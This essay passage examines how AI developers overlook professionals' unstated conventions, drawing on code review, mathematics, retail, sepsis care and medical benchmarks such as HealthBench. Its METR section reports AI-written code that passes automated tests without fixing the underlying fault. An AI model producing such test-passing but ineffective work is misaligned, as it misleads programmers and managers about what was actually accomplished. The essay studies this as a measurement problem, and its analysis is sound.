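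METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers would accept the code that passed automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes written by human programmers. Nearly all of the AI changes had passed the tests, and the projects had already accepted the human ones. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

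The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted before. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and maintainers would accept its code for 24, the adjusted rate is 24/0.68, or about 35%, so the test score is 25 percentage points too high. On average, METR found a gap between test scores and acceptance rates of 24.2 points after the adjustment and 34.9 before it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

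The missed assumption is what programmers mean by a finished change. A maintainer expects code that solves the problem without breaking anything else, follows the project's style and is no longer than necessary, because other people will have to read and edit it for years. New contributors learn these expectations when a maintainer sends their work back. The tests that came with the original changes did not need to cover any of this, since a person would also read the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* similarly notes that programmers wrote such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with maintainers, and not to define what any correct solution must do.

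OpenAI is concerned that the tests can be too strict and fail good code. METR checked for this by having maintainers review some code that had failed. The grader had rejected a valid solution for only 1 of the 27 problems. So the tests in these projects were mostly too lenient, although the sample is small.

METR's maintainers rejected some code because it passed its tests without fixing the fault, and some because it worked but was badly written. A programmer who trusted the tests would wrongly think that the first kind had fixed the fault. Badly written code would give the programmer more work later, but wouldn't mislead them about whether the software worked. In both cases, though, the test score could mislead a manager who took it as the share of real problems that the model could handle.

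METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments, and that better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That result is weak, because when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a margin of error far larger than the figure itself.

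It is hard to see an injustice here, because the people who build and test AI programming tools are programmers themselves and can hardly be prejudiced against programming as an occupation. Automated tests are also much cheaper than a maintainer's time. This case supports the explanation that developers go without experts' judgement because of its cost. It also shows that a team can leave out a convention that many of its own members follow at work.

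### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". About a week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists objected that AI companies use solved problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. They did not dispute that AI systems can now solve important problems.

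A Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), describes the argument made by 25 Fields medalists. Mathematicians use famous unsolved problems as landmarks. In the past, solving one usually meant finding a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, and after some decades it might appear in a textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a good proxy for growing understanding. If companies now produce solutions as fast as they can, that number may grow without a similar growth in understanding.

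Suppose mathematicians solve 10 well-known problems in one year, and 8 of the solutions contain a method that others can use. The next year AI systems solve 100, and mathematicians have time to extract a usable method from 12 of the solutions. The number of solved problems has risen tenfold, but the number of usable methods has risen by only half. Someone who judged progress by the number of solved problems would be badly misled, even though every proof was correct.

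Mathematics still gained in this example, so a misleading measure is not enough to show that AI companies are harming the field. The medallists gave other reasons for thinking so. Companies announce some solutions too quickly to write them up properly or cite the earlier work they draw on, which leads to disputes over credit and plagiarism. Students may lose the research training they get from struggling with problems. The medallists also argued that even a correct new idea needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it with what others know.

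The mathematician Michael Harris (2026) had voiced a similar worry in June. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, he wrote that industry publicity was spreading a distorted picture of mathematics, whose main goal is to expand human understanding. After the statement, 정 (2026) interviewed the Korean mathematician Eom Sang-il for *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. Eom called the statement timely. He said that mathematicians traditionally take time to develop a result and explain it in lectures, and that recent announcements of AI solutions had involved very little of this.

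By 18 September the statement had more than 7,000 signatures, but Tim Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, wrote a blog post about why he had not signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does AI research at Google DeepMind and was giving his own opinion. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". What mathematicians accept as a proof has changed before, from geometric constructions to symbols and then to arguments that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures) already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively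 too.

AI companies also have a good reason to count solved problems, since anyone can check the answers, while there is no agreed way to prove that a model has deepened human understanding. Nguyen and the medallists disagree mostly about what will happen to AI proofs after publication. Researchers could study this by taking problems of similar fame, some solved by people and some by AI, and counting how many later papers use each proof's method rather than only its result. If mathematicians had taken up the AI methods as often as the human ones after five years, Nguyen's optimism would look justified.

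If an AI solution used mathematicians' work without crediting them, they would have a complaint as knowers, close to what Mollema calls epistemic labour invalidation. Each such complaint depends on the facts of the particular proof. The complaint about benchmarks is different because the companies are using their own idea of progress in place of the mathematicians'. That also happens in contributory injustice, but mathematicians have many ways to make themselves heard. Newspapers on several continents reported the medallists' views within days, and even a critic at an AI laboratory accepted their main premise.

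### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who had the missing knowledge | What was misleading | Was anyone wronged as a knower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep farming | Farmers, about grazing; perhaps ecologists, about soil | The forecast and the advice | Probably the farmers |
| A-Lab | Chemists outside the team | The claim of novelty; the identifications are in dispute | No sign of it |
| AI-written code | Maintainers | The test score, and some of the code | No sign of it |
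| Mathematics | Mathematicians | The measure of progress, not the proofs | Possibly people whose work went uncredited |

The claim about misleading systems holds outside medicine, though only the farming case shows people making costly decisions because of the error. In the A-Lab and software cases, people with the right training found the problem by looking at the same material again. The mathematics case does not support the claim, because a correct proof misleads nobody about the theorem. It supports the narrower point that a proxy that worked for years can stop working when people begin to aim at it or use it for something new. The use of healthcare costs as a proxy for need also illustrated this point.

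Only the farming case gives much support to the claim about injustice. The scientists ignored what farmers knew about sheep, which spoiled an experiment and led to harmful advice. But the injustice does not explain the most famous error, the three-week forecast, which failed because of soil chemistry that the farmers had not claimed to know. Collins and colleagues give the reverse example, an injustice without an error. On the usual account of the discovery of DNA's structure, James Watson and Francis Crick wronged Rosalind Franklin by using her X-ray results without properly crediting her, but their model was correct.

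In the A-Lab and the software tests, developers missed assumptions held in their own profession or a neighbouring one, which counts against the idea that developers miss a profession's assumptions mainly because they look down on its members. But people know about these two cases because the experts had the standing to object in public, or because METR paid them for their opinion. A group with less standing might raise the same objection without it ever reaching a journal, so well-documented disputes probably underrepresent injustices.

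Prejudice in Fricker's sense resists counterevidence, so developers' response to an objection is better evidence of prejudice than their original mistake. The A-Lab team reexamined its X-ray patterns and withdrew part of its claim. The scientists in Cumbria heard a specific, correct warning about fences but carried on until the experiment failed.

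## Does involving experts correct the problem?

The sheep experiment in Cumbria showed that contact with experts does not guarantee a better result. The three positions on neglected knowledge differ about what a project needs. If neglect is simply an error, developers need only the missing information, and a one-page note about blank boxes would work as well as having a nurse on the team. If neglect is an injustice, nurses also need some say over the system, because a team can collect their knowledge and then ignore it. And if a profession's assumptions are often wrong, developers who consult its members will build the profession's mistakes into the software unless someone checks the results against what happens to patients.

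### Five ways to involve a community

Developers can involve experts at any stage, from before they choose a task until long after the system is in use.

| Method, in the order of a project | What it can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the work before choosing a task | Habits people don't think to mention, and whether the planned system would help | Weeks of an observer's time |
| Ask what each data field means to those who fill it in | Conventions such as the blank box | A few hours of staff time, again at every new site |
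| Record the assumptions with the system | Mistakes that a later reader can spot | Work to keep the record current, and some loss of secrecy |
| Have experts judge outputs in real use | Failures that the developers' tests missed | Expert time on every case |
| Give experts a way to change or stop the system | Objections that developers would otherwise overrule | Delay, and the risk that experts block something useful |

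Observation can change what a team builds, as Diana Forsythe's fieldwork did for the migraine program. Asking concrete questions about the data takes much less work. A nurse asked "Is this field reliable?" will probably say yes, but a single answer to "When would you leave this box blank?" would reveal the convention.

### Two projects at a fashion company

Finding the right person to ask is harder in a large company than on one ward. In a 2024 working paper, *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran describe four years among the AI developers of a multinational fashion company they call Weave. They compare a project that succeeded with one that failed, though the same developers interviewed and observed experts in the same way in both.

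In the successful project, the developers wanted to improve how Weave distributed about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. Ten employees called allocators made these decisions, and all reported to one manager, who told them to make time for the developers. Allocation was the core of their job, and they all did it in much the same way. Their software forecast each store's sales, but they often overrode its forecasts. "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while," one explained. The developers could not put that feeling into software, but they could see that the forecasts were poor. They built a better forecasting model and left the allocators' screens as they were. Allocation decisions improved measurably in a small trial, and by early 2022 all the allocators had the new tool.

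The other project was meant to help stores schedule their staff. The developers picked nine of the 180 or so store managers to interview, and reached five. Scheduling was a minor part of these managers' work, and they had little time to discuss it. Managers across the company also disagreed on what a good schedule was. Finance managers wanted low payroll costs relative to sales, and district managers wanted staffing to follow the number of customers. Store managers wanted to keep their most experienced salespeople happy by giving them a full 40 hours.

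The interviews did reveal what one set of data meant. Store managers had to use a spreadsheet to calculate how many hours of work they could schedule without exceeding a payroll target. One admitted to entering a random number and adjusting it until the spreadsheet showed the target. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814. A developer who treated these entries as real plans would have misread them as badly as the developer who dropped the blank charts.

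The developers at Weave knew all this and still built a tool for setting payroll targets. They were under pressure to finish, and the finance managers were the group most involved in the project. In a trial at 20 stores the tool had no effect on revenue or costs, apparently because store managers ignored it. Weave abandoned it in November 2023.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that developers learn more from experts when one group clearly controls a task, when the task is central to that group's work, and when all its members do it the same way. With only two projects, we can't tell which of these conditions mattered, or whether the difference between the tasks explains the result. Forecasting sales is a standard machine learning problem, while scheduling involved a conflict over whose interests should come first.

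The scheduling project still counts against the view that information is enough. The developers had learned that store managers disregarded payroll targets, but the store managers had no influence over the project and could object only by ignoring the finished tool. The injustice view would predict this, but it is not evidence of prejudice. The developers dropped the store managers' idea of a good schedule because they expected the finance and district managers to reject it, not because they disbelieved anyone.

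### Writing the assumptions down

A hospital that buys a finished system had no part in these conversations, so it depends on what the developers disclose. Doctors usually get an accuracy score, and perhaps a technical explanation of each result, such as a heat map of the image. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors cannot judge from either whether they can rely on the system in their own clinic. Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred images. In clinics, where many images were blurred or badly lit, it often could not read them and became a burden on the nurses.

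Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", an account of the people and decisions behind a system. It would cover:

- what the developers wanted the system to do, and in which settings
- how doctors and other users influenced the design
- which measures of accuracy the developers chose
- which value judgements they built in, since these affect risks such as overtreatment
- who will check the system for bias and failures once it is in use

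An accuracy score has been compared to a consent form for surgery. Patients accept the form because they already trust the training, certification and oversight behind the surgeon, and the score needs similar support.

Developers can disclose only the assumptions they know about. The developer in the nursing example did not know that a blank meant normal skin, but could have written "we treated blank boxes as missing and dropped 60 of 100 charts", and any nurse who read that would have objected. An institutional explanation would be most useful if it described what developers did to the data, including steps that seemed too routine to mention. The proposal's obvious weaknesses are that busy staff may not read the document and that companies such as the makers of NarxCare and COMPAS prefer to keep their methods secret.

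Some companies now record experts' assumptions inside the system. Meta (2026) describes an AI agent that contains the reasoning of its experts in one area of compliance, where assessments could take days of research and were sometimes inconsistent. Such a record lets people who would never have met the experts see their assumptions. It could also keep a convention in use after the experts have abandoned it, which Hardalupas calls calcification. Each entry therefore needs a date and someone responsible for revising it.

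### Experts who review the results

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch an AI system's mistakes. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, who studied the five disappointing radiology tools, also watched radiologists use AI in three departments of a large American hospital. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), they report that the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without reasons, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain than before.

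Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly used the AI's results in their own reasoning. They related its conclusions to what they already knew, using what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". For example, a radiologist might return to a spot that the AI had marked and work out why it might have done so. This took a lot of time from people who were already overworked. The radiologists who diagnosed breast cancer or assessed children's bone age either routinely ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

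A doctor's signature on a result is therefore weak evidence that the doctor has checked it. Counting how often doctors overrule the AI wouldn't show whether they check its results either, because a department could accept or reject every result without examining any of them. The three departments used AI for different diagnoses, so the study can't establish why only one of them did the extra work. But it suggests that hospitals have to give experts time to correct a system if they want them to do so.

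### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina worked with its clinical staff to build a sepsis warning system called Sepsis Watch, which Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The developers trained a model on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis within four hours. At the same time, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out how staff would use the predictions, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

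They responded by sending the predictions to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team. From November 2018, these nurses reviewed a list of emergency patients who had sepsis or were at high risk of it, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The nurse contacted the doctor in charge, who made the diagnosis. The software then tracked whether the patient received each recommended treatment within three and six hours.

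Duke says it has since doubled its compliance with the three-hour standard, which it reports to the federal government every quarter. The standard counts only patients who received every step on time. Before the launch, 62% of patients received antibiotics on time and 90% had blood cultures taken on time, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, so neither figure could have doubled.

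This is a good result, but it measures how promptly staff gave treatment, not how many patients survived. It is also hard to say what caused it, because the trial had 32,003 participants but no control group, according to MedPath's record. The researchers planned to send staff regular reports on their own compliance, according to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, and such reports might have improved care without any AI.

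Another hospital also sent its sepsis alerts to nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor. Its team reasoned that emergency doctors, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time, might not open the chart in which an alert appears, whereas nurses open charts often. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths fell after the hospital introduced the system. Nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and the patients in those cases were more likely to receive antibiotics promptly. But the researchers add that the alerts may simply have made everyone more aware of sepsis.

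To decide who should receive a warning, both hospitals used knowledge of how an emergency department works. Neither study can separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of a good model.

### Turning professional standards into scores

The developers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot sit with every profession that might use it. Instead, they pay professionals to write tests. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to produce 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

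score = points earned / highest possible points

In this invented example, two answers respond to a patient with chest pain.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the likely causes | +6 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other medicines | +4 | Yes | No |
| Gives a wrong drug dose | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

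Many doctors would prefer the short, safe answer B, but A scores higher because the points for its extra detail outweigh the penalty for the wrong dose. Even the maximum penalty of −10 would only produce a tie. The weights therefore matter as much as the criteria, and *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear rationale for its weights.

The criteria can also contain background assumptions. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, Manvi S and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench to test a chatbot that gives women in Mumbai advice on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions and scored poorly, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly. Asked about breastfeeding in public, it correctly said that Indian law does not forbid it, but lost points for leaving out American law. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it named fish sold in India,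 while the criterion listed fish sold in the United States. Another question was "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The chatbot read 48 as hours, while the physicians who wrote the criterion had read it as the woman's age.

The criteria were sometimes fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and could not sleep, and she asked for medicines. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor, and lost points for not mentioning antidepressants. Dey and colleagues defend the answer, arguing that a chatbot should not recommend prescription drugs. But the chatbot could have told her that effective medicines exist without prescribing them. The researchers worked with the charity that built the chatbot, and they do not say how many of the 244 scores were unfair.

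*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), a study of HealthBench by researchers in Japan, similarly reports that translation alone is not enough, because clinical norms and health systems differ. Clinicians have since reviewed an adapted version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026).

OpenAI's physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). A panel of physicians rated answers from the model GPT-5.5 Instant above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. The panel also found that the model's answers failed to adapt to local healthcare less often than the physicians' answers did. So newer models may avoid some of the mistakes that a flawed criterion would encourage. But the panel could only apply physicians' standards, and would not have noticed an assumption that all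 its members shared.

Researchers who think medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes checked a newer test, HealthBench Professional, against official guidelines (*Position*, 2026). The guidelines supported 881 of the test's 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. Guidelines can be out of date, so a contradiction does not show which is right. Only evidence of what happened to patients could show that, as in the knee study.

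### Judging the work without a checklist

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals ranked pieces of work without being told whether a person or an AI had produced them. The graders could therefore use know-how that they might not have been able to write down as criteria. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time.

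The test leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unstated knowledge or on communication with other people, and its instructions contain all the context a task needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may be better at this. Even so, a high score on the full version means that a model can do the work once a professional has spelled out the background assumptions, and on a real ward nobody would have told the model what a blank box means.

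A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing work is, so an employer who knows only how often the model won can't tell whether its failures were minor or serious. Other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis.

### Token or exploitative participation

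Critics of participation object that developers may consult experts for show, or take their knowledge and give little back. Díaz and Smith's review supports the first objection. It found that experts mostly labelled data and rarely helped decide what a system should do. Weave's allocators illustrate the second. They were keen to help and made many suggestions, and one told the developers that with perfect forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore". By the end of 2023 the company employed about half as many allocators, because the new forecasts left less for them to do.

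The developers believed the allocators and acted on what they said, so this was not a testimonial injustice. People can be fully believed and still lose their jobs as a result. A team can reduce the unfairness by agreeing beforehand on payment, credit and what will happen to people's work. The experts whom Szymanski and colleagues studied took part because they trusted the university and wanted to shape a tool for their own community, but they found it hard to write scoring criteria without knowing more about AI. The researchers recommend teaching experts about the technology and asking for their consent more openly.

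Observation can also wrong the people observed. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that researchers often treat marginalised people as "worthy of being observed but not worthy of being observers". They write mainly about trans women, and want participants to control how others come to know them. In practice, researchers would start from the community's vocabulary and let its members check the researchers' interpretations. Most professions do not face comparable prejudice, but showing nurses the notes about their ward would still be worthwhile because they would probably correct some mistakes.

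### Experts who disagree

If physicians can't agree on what a good answer is, consulting them may only replace one arbitrary standard with another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements and found that in 22.5% of cases, physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. They mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad. Very little of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others.

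Some of the disagreement is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. If physicians would otherwise disagree in 20% of cases, for instance, they would then disagree in about 39%. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving physicians more information, but only slightly, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, most of which remains unexplained.

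At Weave, finance managers and store managers wanted different things from a schedule, so more information would not have helped. Someone had to choose between them, and an honest record of the system's assumptions would include who chose and why.

### Who speaks for a profession

The experts developers consult tend to be senior. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to write tasks for GDPval, and looked for a history of promotion and management responsibility. A manager may know how staff should fill in a form but not how they do it at 4 am. Seniority can also affect measurements. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, used a group of 90 physicians, most of them junior, and a group of 45, most of them senior. An automated grader agreed somewhat better with one group than the other (0.78 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), so its apparent accuracy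 depended on which group it was compared with.

Patients are often left out altogether. Dey and colleagues noticed that HealthBench rewards long, guideline-style answers, whereas the women they work with prefer short, clear instructions. Doctors cannot always supply this knowledge for patients, as the neurologists on the migraine project discovered. Developers can recruit the people who fill in the forms and those who will read the answers, as well as the best-qualified people. This costs more and will produce more disagreement, but otherwise the system will follow the assumptions of whoever was easiest to reach.

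### Missing comparisons

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to work with or without experts. Successful projects may have had better data, more money or an easier task, as one of the projects at Weave probably did. Reviewers have not been able to fill this gap by combining studies. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that studies of prediction models in hospitals varied too much in design and in what they measured.

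Researchers could run a controlled comparison by giving many development teams the same nursing charts and randomly assigning the teams to four groups. One group would get only the charts, another would also get a written guide to the nurses' conventions, a third could question a nurse, and a fourth would work with a nurse who could stop the system's release. The researchers would then test every system on a separate set of patients examined by a specialist.

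If teams with the written guide did as well as teams with a nurse, the main problem was missing information. If the systems improved only when a nurse could stop the release, the nurses' influence mattered too. The researchers should include patients with dark skin, on whom nurses may overlook early pressure sores. If all the teams that learned the nurses' conventions missed those sores, they had copied the profession's mistake. The researchers would also have to ask the nurses how the teams had treated them, because accuracy tests could not show this.
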